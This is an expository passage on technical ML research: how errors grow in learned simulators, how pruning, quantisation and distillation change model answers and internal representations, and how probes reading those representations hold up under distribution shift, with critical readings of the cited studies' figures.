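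Repeated digits are an extreme case, but *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related result that isn't limited to a repeated last token. In ordinary text, wording also becomes harder to recover from one vector as the text gets longer. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct Wikipedia passages from a single vector in Llama-3.1-8B. A word-matching score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages, while scores for meaning and topic declined more slowly. The missing words may still be present in the vector but inaccessible to these decoders.

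### How simulation error grows

A learned simulator starts from a known state and repeatedly applies a network $\hat{f}$ that imitates the true rule $f$. Let $E_t$ be the distance between the simulated state $\hat{z}_t$ and the true state $z_t$ after $t$ steps. The next error has two parts:

$$E_{t+1} \le \underbrace{\|\hat{f}(\hat{z}_t) - f(\hat{z}_t)\|}_{\text{new error, at most } e} + \underbrace{\|f(\hat{z}_t) - f(z_t)\|}_{\text{old error, at most } L E_t}$$

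The new error comes from the network's imperfect imitation. The old error changes because the true rule moves two nearby states closer together or further apart, by a factor of at most $L$ per step. Starting from $E_0 = 0$, the bound is $e$ after one step, $e + Le$ after two, and after $T$ steps

$$E_T \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) = e\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply $eT$ if $L = 1$. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound in this form. With $e = 0.01$ it gives:

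| Growth factor $L$ | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

A marble rolling to rest in a bowl has $L$ below 1, because it ends up at the bottom wherever it started. Colliding billiard balls have $L$ above 1. The three systems in the table look similar after ten steps, so a short test may not reveal which kind of system a simulator is imitating. Better accuracy also helps only a little when errors multiply. With $L = 1.1$, halving $e$ means the error takes only about seven more steps to reach a given size.

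These figures are upper limits, and real errors may partly cancel. But the bound also assumes that $e$ holds at every state the simulation visits. A one-step test usually starts each prediction from a true state, whereas a simulation starts from its own slightly wrong states, which may be unlike anything in the training data. The network's error there can be much larger than the error measured in the test.

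### Comparing learned simulators with known ones

*Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested learned simulators in 3D mazes with fixed maps, where each sequence of actions has one correct outcome. It compared the predicted images with the true ones, frame by frame. A simulator that used the agent's true coordinates and direction kept its error near zero over long runs. A simulator with the same architecture that used a compressed representation learned from images soon drifted from the true path.

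Xia and colleagues conclude that the main limit was the representation rather than the network that predicts its next value. They attribute this to the representation's geometry, since a code trained to reconstruct images may place neighbouring positions far apart. Training it to keep nearby moments close together greatly reduced the drift. But the comparison with true coordinates also involves missing information, because a single image can't distinguish between two corridors that look identical.

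Another way to test a simulator is to change the physics. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) studied DreamerV3, a widely used learned simulator, on a task in which a two-legged figure learns to walk. They varied ground friction across 13 levels, gave DreamerV3 five observations from each run, and had it predict up to 64 more steps. For each step, they measured how far the figure's height and vertical speed departed from motion at constant velocity.

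The departures grew in the real simulator as the ground became more slippery, with a fitted slope of −0.22 on logarithmic scales. The slope in DreamerV3's predictions was −0.009, indistinguishable from zero. Yet friction strongly affected how well the figure walked, with its reward falling from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1.

Schäfer and colleagues take this as a sign that the model continues patterns of motion without representing the forces behind them. However, the five observations in the input cover less than one walking cycle and may not reveal the friction. They studied one figure and one family of models, and their measure doesn't give the distance between predicted and true paths.

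Language models can simulate worlds described in text. *From Word to World* (2025) tested whether action sequences that worked in a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model's simulation also worked in the real environment. Consistency scores were 96%, 91% and 92% in three structured text environments, but typically below 80% in WebShop, an online shop with varied search results. A simulation could get many details wrong and still pass this test, because the actions only have to work in the real environment.

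*PAN* (2025) tested video-generating models over one to nine rounds of actions. All of them became less consistent, some by about two thirds. PAN, the paper's own model, stayed much more consistent than a system with the same underlying video generator, so good single-step generation didn't ensure a stable simulation. The test had no known simulator to compare the videos with, so a model's videos could stay consistent and still misrepresent the world.

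### Limiting the growth

One remedy is to add noise to the past states that a network sees during training, as Liu and colleagues did with their planetary models. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) helps explain why this can work, because it bounds the error using the learned network's growth factor instead of the true rule's. A network trained to predict the correct next state from slightly wrong inputs becomes less sensitive to small errors, which lowers its growth factor. The noise needs to be modest, since too much would teach the network to ignore real differences between states and make larger errors at each step.

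Developers can also train a simulator on long runs of its own predictions, so that it learns to handle the states it will encounter. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared predicted images from simulated robot tasks. By step 100, a baseline model's predictions were severely corrupted in all three examples from one set of tasks. The predictions of a model trained on recursive predictions degraded less, and those of a version that added the paper's own training method degraded least. The comparison covers six examples judged by eye.

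*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposed predicting several steps at once, which reduces the number of times errors can feed back. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) therefore counts how many times a model generates a prediction, as well as how many steps the environment takes. With $L = 1.1$, five predictions of ten steps each would lower the bound at step 50 from 11.6 to 0.73 if each prediction still added an error of only 0.01. Predicting ten steps ahead is usually harder than predicting one, so the actual gain would be smaller.

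Fresh observations limit the error most directly, at least in the variables they reveal. If the simulator returns to the true state every ten steps, the bound for $L = 1.1$ never exceeds 0.16. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common version of this in which an agent trains on many short simulations that branch off from real states. It reports that the bound on the gap between simulated and real rewards then grows with the length of each branch. Schäfer and colleagues found that a walker trained on imagined runs of 64 steps reached a reward of about 400, compared with about 955 for one trained on runs of 15 steps, although they don't claim that simulation error caused the difference.

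## What changes when a trained network is compressed or trained further

Developers often alter a network after training it, usually to make it cheaper to run. Three common methods can each change what information the network's representations keep.

Pruning removes parameters. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, sets the weights with the smallest magnitudes to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. Some methods remove weights gradually during training, and others remove them afterwards or delete whole layers.

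Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Many language models use 16 bits per weight. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software gives each small group of weights its own scale and rounds each weight to the nearest available value. This shrinks a model with 32 billion weights from 64 gigabytes to about 16.

Distillation trains a student network to imitate the outputs of a teacher network, which is usually stronger. The student learns only from these outputs, so its internal vectors need not resemble the teacher's.

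Pruning and quantisation are well suited to experiments because researchers can increase the compression step by step while the world and the test data stay fixed. Any systematic change in the network's answers must then come from the compression. Distillation isolates the effect of compression less well because the student network also learns new material.

### Averages that hide uneven losses

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two networks can differ by chance, so they trained 30 at each level of compression and compared the groups. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than average. They counted an image as changed if the compressed networks' most common label for it differed from that of the uncompressed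 networks.

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

With 70% of the weights removed, overall accuracy had fallen by less than two percentage points, but for more than a third of the classes, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average change. The smallest counts of such classes mean little, because about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass by chance at the significance level the researchers used. Using 16-bit weights barely affects accuracy but still changed the labels the network gave to 2,019 images, which suggests that many labels also change because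 of random variation in training.

The images whose classification changed after pruning were unusually hard. Uncompressed networks correctly classified only 39.81% of the images that changed classification at 90% pruning. In a sample of 1,230 images, 85 people judged that 43.55% of the images whose classification changed required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. They also found that 20.05% of the images whose classification changed had a wrong or inadequate official label, compared with 8.9% of the others, so a new answer on such an image isn't necessarily worse.

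Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested whether the losses fall on groups that are rare in the training data. Their networks had to say whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training set and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The reported error rates and relative changes work out as follows:

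| Error | Men, before and after | Women, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled blond, but isn't | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.38% |
| Blond, but not labelled so | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |

Hooker and colleagues stress the first row, where the error rate rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women, but both increases are under half a percentage point. In the second row, which concerns the rare group itself, the networks missed most blond men even before pruning, and pruning added more misses among women than among men. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The experiment is good evidence that a stable average can hide large changes in particular errors. Whether the rare group lost most depends on which error one counts and whether one measures the increase in proportion or in percentage points.

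### Answers that change while accuracy doesn't

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. After compression, 50 of its right answers have become wrong and 50 of its wrong answers have become right. It still gets 700 right, so its accuracy is unchanged at 70%, but 100 answers have switched:

$$\text{accuracy change} = \frac{50-50}{1000} = 0, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{50+50}{1000} = 10\%$$

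*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out that newly wrong and newly right answers cancel out in the accuracy, but both count toward the flip rate. Anyone who relied on the original model for those first 50 questions now gets wrong answers.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured flips in the Llama 2 and Yi chat models under six quantisation schemes and on seven benchmarks. Accuracy typically stayed within two percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused almost no flips. Pruning weights and dropping layers also steadily increased flips but hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

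Dutta and colleagues use the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's best and second-best options, to explain why damage to a model makes so many wrong answers right. When the margin is narrow, a small disturbance can swap the two options, and margins are narrower when the model is wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. In the example above, the 50 losses are 7% of the right answers, and the 50 gains are 17% of the wrong ones.

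Flips therefore occur mainly where the model was nearly undecided, and some would occur without any compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the model, changing the software that runs it or grouping its inputs differently. A flip rate that doesn't subtract this background level overstates the effect of compression.

Compression also changes individual outputs in newer models, with little loss of accuracy. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026), Chen, Beyer and colleagues rounded most of the weights of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to four bits. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points, but the model's top choice for the next token changed at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, depending on the text. Many of these changes may be harmless, such as a different word with the same meaning.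 *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which judge which of two answers is better. In one of them, 4-bit quantisation flipped 2.68% of the judgements, while accuracy fell by 0.34 percentage points.

Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, looked for a rule that predicts how many choices will change. She made 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 open models and compared each with its original on the same text. If $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to token $v$, their total variation is

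$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

Averaged over positions, total variation nearly equalled the share of top choices that changed. The median ratio of changed choices to total variation was 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.05 typically goes with a change in about 5% of top choices. The relationship was nearly the same for quantisation, pruning and random noise in the weights. Compression seems to disturb close decisions much as random noise would, although the same number of changed choices may do more harm in one case than in another.

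Flip counts can also mislead when the original model was guessing. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vicuna-7B scored 52% on a two-option test both before and after 6-bit quantisation, but answered only 29.4% of the questions correctly both times. Two independent guessers who each scored 52% would both be right on about 27% of the questions. The original model's right answers were mostly luck, so quantisation had little knowledge to remove.

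Answers can also stay the same while the evidence behind them weakens. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4-bit quantisation changed only 265 of 9,000 answers that vision–language models gave about images. But it could shift a model's scores for "yes" and "no" towards those it gives when an average replaces the image. This shift bears more directly on fidelity than a changed answer does, because it suggests that the image had less influence on the answer.

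### Whether rare knowledge goes first

Hooker's results suggest that a compressed language model should lose obscure facts before common ones, but studies of current models disagree on whether this happens. In support, *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) reports that pruning and quantisation remove rare answers first. It adds that aggregate scores understate this loss because they mostly reflect common knowledge. This matters in medicine, for example, where the right diagnosis may be uncommon. *ACE-Compression* (2026) similarly found that models kept broad academic knowledge better than detailed knowledge about particular roles, with a modest gap under quantisation and a wider one under pruning.

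*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) sorted questions by the popularity of their subject and found no systematic tendency for compressed models to lose obscure facts faster. On one of its two datasets, knowledge of popular subjects usually lost the larger share of its original accuracy. For example, if a model's accuracy fell from 80% to 60% on popular subjects and from 20% to 16% on obscure ones, it would lose a quarter of its original accuracy on the popular subjects and a fifth on the obscure ones. It would still know far less about the obscure subjects. The few obscure facts that a model could recall before compression may also be ones it had learned unusually well.

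Compression losses depend on more than how rare a fact is. In *UniComp* (2026), a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B pruned with the Wanda method kept 83.66% of its performance on knowledge tests but only 40.15% on reasoning tests. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantised small models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define, so a vocabulary test would have missed the loss. Together these results support the claim that compression causes uneven losses, but not a general rule that the rarest facts are lost first.

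### Information that has moved

Changing a representation may move information within it without losing any. Suppose the block-sorting robot's vector has two numbers, with shape in the first and colour in the second. Further training rotates the space by 90 degrees, so that shape is now in the second number and colour, with its sign reversed, is in the first. A probe that reads shape from the first number now reads colour, so it is right half the time if shape and colour are unrelated. A new probe that reads shape from the second number is always right.

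The same holds in any number of dimensions. If a rotation $R$ turns every vector $z$ into $Rz$, turning the probe's weights $w$ in the same way restores its output exactly:

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rz) = w \cdot z$$

Applying the same rotation to every vector leaves fidelity unchanged. To tell whether information has moved or been lost, researchers can train a new probe on the altered network. If the new probe matches the old probe's original score, that kind of probe can still recover the information. If it scores lower, the information may be gone or only harder to read.

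Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared four open language models with their distilled versions, which DeepSeek had made by training the originals further on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos trained linear probes on the original models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the distilled models. He measured rotation as the angle between the original and distilled models' "safety directions", each of which runs from the average vector for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. He scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

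| Original model | Probe on original | Same probe on distilled model | New probe on distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The fixed probes worked about as well as before, and the new ones did slightly better, so there is no sign that distillation removed this information. The safety direction rotated about as much as 38 control directions built from unrelated labels, so the rotation was not specific to safety. The developers' own chat versions of the same models gave a similar result, with rotations of 17.1° to 33.6° and AUC changes between −0.006 and +0.027.

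A rotation of 35° should reduce a fixed probe's performance only slightly. If the two kinds of request form equal round clouds, a probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ retains a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them, or 82% at 35°. For the distilled Llama model, that would lower the AUC from the new probe's 0.930 to about 0.886. The fixed probe scored slightly higher, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect its output.

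The fixed probes were less reliable at flagging harmful requests after distillation. On a separate set of requests that sound harmful but are benign, they wrongly flagged 29% to 42% when applied to the original models and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled ones. Their ranking of requests had largely survived distillation, but the threshold for flagging a request was no longer suitable.

Tsatsos also trained a classifier on the wording alone, using short runs of letters. On the main test set, where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words such as "kill", it reached an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes on the original models. On the separate set, the gap between the classifier and the probes was 0.03 to 0.20. The probes therefore detect more than wording, but how much more depends on the test set. The study covers two model families and one distillation recipe,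 and its requests are labeled by whether a model should refuse them, not by what the models did.

Chen and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation turned the final vector of Qwen3-32B by about 12.5° on average. Rotating the probe can correct for a turn that all inputs share, but if each input's vector turns in its own direction, the effect is noise and no single rotation can undo it.

This noise had little effect on the output because a token's score depends on only one direction in a space of several thousand dimensions. If a vector turns by an angle $\alpha$ in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, its angle to any fixed direction changes on average by about

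$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(d-1)}}$$

For Qwen3-32B this predicts a change about 90 times smaller than the rotation, and the measured change was 79 times smaller. Later layers also partly cancelled errors from earlier ones. When Chen and colleagues blocked this cancellation in 32 of the 64 layers, the final error almost tripled. In a copy of the network with random weights, errors barely cancelled, so the network must have learned to cancel them in training.

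### Drift while performance holds

Representations can also keep changing after a network has learned its task, if training continues on new examples. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, traces this drift to inputs the network has learned to ignore.

The simplest case is a network that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$ output numbers, $y = Wx$, and learns to keep the $m$ directions along which its inputs vary most. Any rotation of the outputs keeps the same information, so there are infinitely many equally good solutions. Once the network has reached one of them, a new example changes the weights by

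$$\Delta W = \eta\,(W x_{\parallel})\,x_{\perp}^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $x_{\parallel}$ is the part of the input that the network keeps and $x_{\perp}$ is the part that it ignores. The change is zero if either part is missing. An example with both parts gives the weights a small push. Later learning corrects any push that harms performance, but it has no reason to reverse a rotation, so small rotations build up at random.

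If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction that the network keeps and a much smaller variance $\lambda$ in every direction that it ignores, the rate of drift is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{\eta^3\lambda^2}{8}(m-1)(n-m)$$

Doubling the variance of the ignored inputs makes the drift four times as fast. With 30 outputs, increasing the number of inputs from 50 to 80 raises the number of ignored directions from 20 to 50 and makes the drift 2.5 times as fast. The drift stops if the network keeps every direction. Simulations matched these predictions closely, and on images of handwritten digits the drift disappeared when the network had as many outputs as inputs.

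The formula applies to linear networks with small learning rates, but Pashakhanloo saw the same effect in a nonlinear network that tracked a position on a ring. Each hidden unit responded to one part of the ring, but that part changed with continued training, so a fixed probe would slowly have become less accurate. The network's output still matched the position almost perfectly. The dot products between the vectors for different positions also stayed stable, so positions that were easy to tell apart remained so.

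## What happens to representations under distribution shift

A probe's score can fall when the inputs change, even if the network stays the same. For example, a medical model's probe that was trained on exam questions may score lower when the model starts to receive doctors' hurried notes.

Suppose a probe reads shape from the vector inside the block-sorting robot, and its score falls when the robot moves to a new warehouse. There are at least three possible explanations:

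- **The new data reveal less.** The warehouse is dim, and cubes and balls look alike in the images.
- **The network encodes the information differently.** It stores the shape of wooden blocks in the vector's first number and the shape of metal blocks in its second, and this warehouse has only metal ones. A probe fails in much the same way if it was really reading colour, and colour no longer goes with shape.
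- **The representation separates the cases less well.** The images are clear, but the network has never met metal blocks and gives metal cubes and metal balls nearly the same vector.

Better lighting helps only if the images are too dim, and a new probe helps only if the vectors still encode shape in a form the probe can read. If the vectors no longer separate cubes from balls, the network itself needs more training.

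### Noisier data

Garg tested a network on meta-analysis, in which statisticians combine several studies of one question, such as trials of the same drug. For this task, the best scores achievable from simple features (the floor) and from the full input (the ceiling) can be calculated exactly.

The studies disagree for two reasons. One is sampling noise, which is larger in small studies and which each study reports as a sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The other is that the true effect may differ between studies, for example because one of them had older patients. No study reports the variance of the true effects, called the heterogeneity $\tau^2$, so it has to be inferred from how much more the results vary than sampling noise would explain.

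The heterogeneity matters because it determines how much weight each study deserves:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

Take two studies with sampling variances of 0.1 and 1. If $\tau^2$ is zero, their weights are 10 and 1, so the more precise study counts ten times as much. If $\tau^2$ is 0.5, the weights are about 1.67 and 0.67, so the more precise study counts only 2.5 times as much. The sum of the weights, called the total precision, falls from 11 to about 2.3.

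Garg trained small transformers to estimate the overall effect from each study's result and sampling variance. The networks never received $\tau^2$. Garg then tested them on smaller and noisier studies. Sampling noise made up 31% of the variance of a typical study's result in the original data and 71% in the new data. These are the $R^2$ scores for the largest network:

| Variable and data | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
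|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total precision (log), original data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Total precision (log), new data | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 82% |
| Heterogeneity, original data | 0 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 84% |
| Heterogeneity, new data | 0 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 85% |

The probe scores fell by more than a third, but so did the ceilings, which are the best scores possible from the data. When each study is noisy, results vary widely between studies by chance, and even an ideal statistician can't tell how much of the variation is real. The network kept about the same share of the available information, so the scores fell because the data contained less information about the world.

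With linear probes, the improvement over the sampling variances alone fell from 0.58 to 0.31 for total precision, which looks like damage to the representation. But the headroom measured with the same probes also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share of headroom achieved stayed at about 95%, which subtracting a baseline would not have revealed.

But the squared error of the networks' own estimates rose 12- to 15-fold in all but the smallest network, which had never reliably learned the task. Garg compared the networks with an ideal estimator that is told $\tau^2$. The networks' error was within 3% of the ideal on the original data and 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal on the new data. These figures imply that the ideal estimator's own error rose roughly sixfold, so some of the increase was unavoidable.

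The remaining gap is partly due to the networks having to infer $\tau^2$. It may also be because their later computations, tuned to the original data, made poor use of the information left in the representation. A stable share of headroom is evidence about the information in a representation, but it doesn't guarantee good outputs.

### Probes that no longer fit

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, studied probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. They kept the test questions fixed and varied the probe's training data. For a test set of trivia questions, they trained probes on other questions from the same set, a mixture of nine other datasets, a single set of medical questions, or articles and conversations that the model had to summarise. Every probe had 1,800 training examples.

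This design rules out two of the explanations. The language model and the test questions stay the same, so the vectors are identical in every condition and can't have become less informative or harder to separate. If one probe scores lower than another, the lower score must come from the rule that probe learned.

The score measures how well a probe identifies bad answers. Discard the answers in order, starting with the one the probe trusts least, and track the average quality of those that remain. A score of 1 means that the probe orders the answers perfectly, 0 means that it does no better than a random order, and a negative score is worse than random. For a nonlinear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three test sets of each kind, the results were:

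| The probe's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The top row shows what refitting can achieve. The vectors contain information about correctness, but a probe trained on other data often fails to detect it. For short answers, trusting those to which the model had given the highest probability worked better than using a probe. That method scored 0.57, and only one of the 11 probing methods ever scored higher on data unlike its training data.

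A linear readout showed the same pattern. On the trivia questions, its rank correlation with answer quality was 0.54 when Stacey and colleagues fitted it to trivia and 0.27 when they fitted it to summaries. On biomedical questions, the correlations were 0.35 and −0.09.

Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relationship between vectors and correctness changes from one dataset to another. The model might encode correctness differently for different tasks, or the probe might have learned something that correlates with correctness in its training data, such as the length or topic of the answer. For short answers, variety in the training data seems to help this probe. Training on several datasets with a different task worked better than training on a single dataset with the same task, both for Llama and for Gemma-2-9B. For long answers, this was also true for Llama, but the single dataset worked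 better for Gemma.

Some choices that had little effect on the score for familiar data had a large effect on unfamiliar data. A probe on Llama's final layer scored 0.54 on short answers from its own dataset, compared with 0.63 for the middle layer. When trained instead on several datasets with a different task, the final-layer probe scored −0.14 and the middle-layer probe 0.35. Comparing the layers only on familiar data would have given a developer little warning of this larger gap.

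The results for long answers depend heavily on how correctness is measured. The figures in the table use AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. By this measure, probes on long biomedical answers scored 0.39 when trained on the same dataset and 0.19 when trained on a different task. When GPT-5 judged correctness instead, for both training and evaluation, the scores were 0.69 and 0.46. Part of the apparent failure on long answers may therefore come from unreliable labels.

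Most of the figures come from a single training run per probe. On one dataset of science questions, the score after training on a different task had a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs, so small differences in the table mean little. The shifts also combine changes in topic, answer length and difficulty, and this experiment can't separate their effects.

### Changing one thing at a time

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate such effects in medicine. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, rewrote every pair in four styles. For example, one question was about the most common cause of right-sided heart failure in its formal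 version, and its clinical-note version was "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"

Linear probes trained on the textbook style, using four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, had an average AUC of 0.775 on held-out questions, only 0.275 above the 0.5 that guessing gives. The last column below gives the share of that margin that each shift removed.

| Change from the textbook style | Average drop in AUC | Share of margin lost |
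|---|---|---|
| Patient's question | 0.047 | 17% |
| Chatty internet style | 0.079 | 29% |
| Clinical note | 0.144 | 52% |
| Questions from MMLU-medical | 0.12 | 44% |
| Questions from MedMCQA | 0.21 | 76% |

Mishra and colleagues' description of the probes as largely robust to writing style is fair for patients' questions, but on clinical notes the probes lost about half of an already modest margin. The average drop across the three styles ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the rule used to choose the layer. Medical specialty mattered less than style. Probes trained on seven specialties lost 0.03 when tested on eight others.

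Training a probe on all four styles raised its AUC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.061 on average. The vectors were the same, so at least part of the loss came from training the standard probe only on textbook prose. A simpler probe, which uses the direction from the average vector for wrong answers to the average for correct ones, also beat the standard probe on clinical notes, by 0.070. The standard probe had apparently overfitted to textbook prose.

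The drop on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, is harder to explain. A change of collection alone isn't enough to cause it, since the same probes lost much less on MMLU-medical. Rewriting 100 of the MedMCQA questions in the MedQA format left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.559 compared with 0.561 before. The effects of style and specialty together would not account for the whole drop.

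Mishra and colleagues suspect that probes trained on MedQA did poorly on MedMCQA because of how examiners wrote the wrong answers, but they reached this by elimination and did not test it. The models may also have learned fewer of the answers in MedMCQA, which would leave less for a probe to separate in their vectors. Probes trained on MedMCQA did poorly on MedQA too, with an AUC of 0.607.

A probe's old threshold may no longer suit the new data, as can also happen after distillation. For one of the language models, the best threshold for calling an answer correct ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

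Probes also worked on a set of 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. The AUC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller models. The sample is small, and the questions differ from exam questions in more than style.

### True and false statements with altered wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a network's vectors separate true from false less clearly when the wording is unfamiliar, which none of the experiments above did. They trained the probes on the altered text as well as testing them on it, so the new probes could still find the information if it had only moved to another direction in the same vector.

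They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The statements came from four datasets. True-False contains simple facts about subjects such as cities and animals, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and OpenBookQA and MMLU contain exam-style questions, which the researchers paired with right or wrong answers. The experiment went as follows:

1. Alter every statement in a dataset in one way. The alterations were one to five typos, stray punctuation marks, negation, an unusual word order like that of Yoda in *Star Wars*, and machine translation into French or Spanish.
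2. Measure the perplexity of the altered text, which is high when the model finds each next token surprising. It serves as a stand-in for how unlike the training data the text is.
3. Save the model's vector at the last token of each statement. Train a linear probe and a small nonlinear one to separate true statements from false ones, and measure the AUC on held-out statements. As a third method, ask the model itself whether the statement is correct.
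4. Fit a straight line to the AUC as a function of perplexity. A steeper downward slope means that the separation gets worse faster as the text becomes more unusual.

For Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on True-False. Across the four datasets, the nonlinear probe started between 0.75 and 0.98. Its slopes for four of the models were:

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
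|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that language models' knowledge is shallow and tied to the form in which it appeared in training. Asking the model directly also worked less well on unusual text, with a slope of −0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B on True-False. The probe's scores fell at least as fast on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

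The slopes are hard to compare. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't be below −1. A slope divides the loss in AUC by the rise in perplexity, so it can be steep because perplexity hardly rose. A flat slope may simply mean that the probe never worked. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes because its AUC on True-False was only 0.59 before any alteration.

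Translating the text into French or Spanish lowered the AUC sharply without measurably raising the perplexity, which weakens the link between AUC and perplexity. The result was still ordinary text in either language, but the translation may have garbled names or facts, and the models may know less in those languages.

Negation changed neither the perplexity nor the AUC of the trained probes. Because negation flips the truth value of every statement, a probe trained only on negated statements could use the original direction with its sign reversed, even if the word "not" had no effect on the model's representations. The unchanged AUC therefore doesn't establish that the models still represent truth correctly under negation. When Haller and colleagues prompted the model directly to judge whether statements were true, negation did lower the AUC.

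The highest possible score on the altered text is also unknown. If a typo turns "1066" into "1068", a true statement becomes false but is still labeled true. Even someone who knew every fact would be marked wrong on such statements, so the highest possible score is below 1. Without an estimate of that score, some of the drop may be due to the text rather than the network, as in the meta-analysis experiment.

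The probes may also have missed information held at other layers or tokens. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, which favours the originals. They also read only the last token, and reordering the words changes which one comes last. Among the 57 topics in MMLU, the five with by far the longest questions had the five steepest slopes. A possible explanation is that the last token's representation summarises a long, damaged passage poorly, though those topics may differ in other ways.

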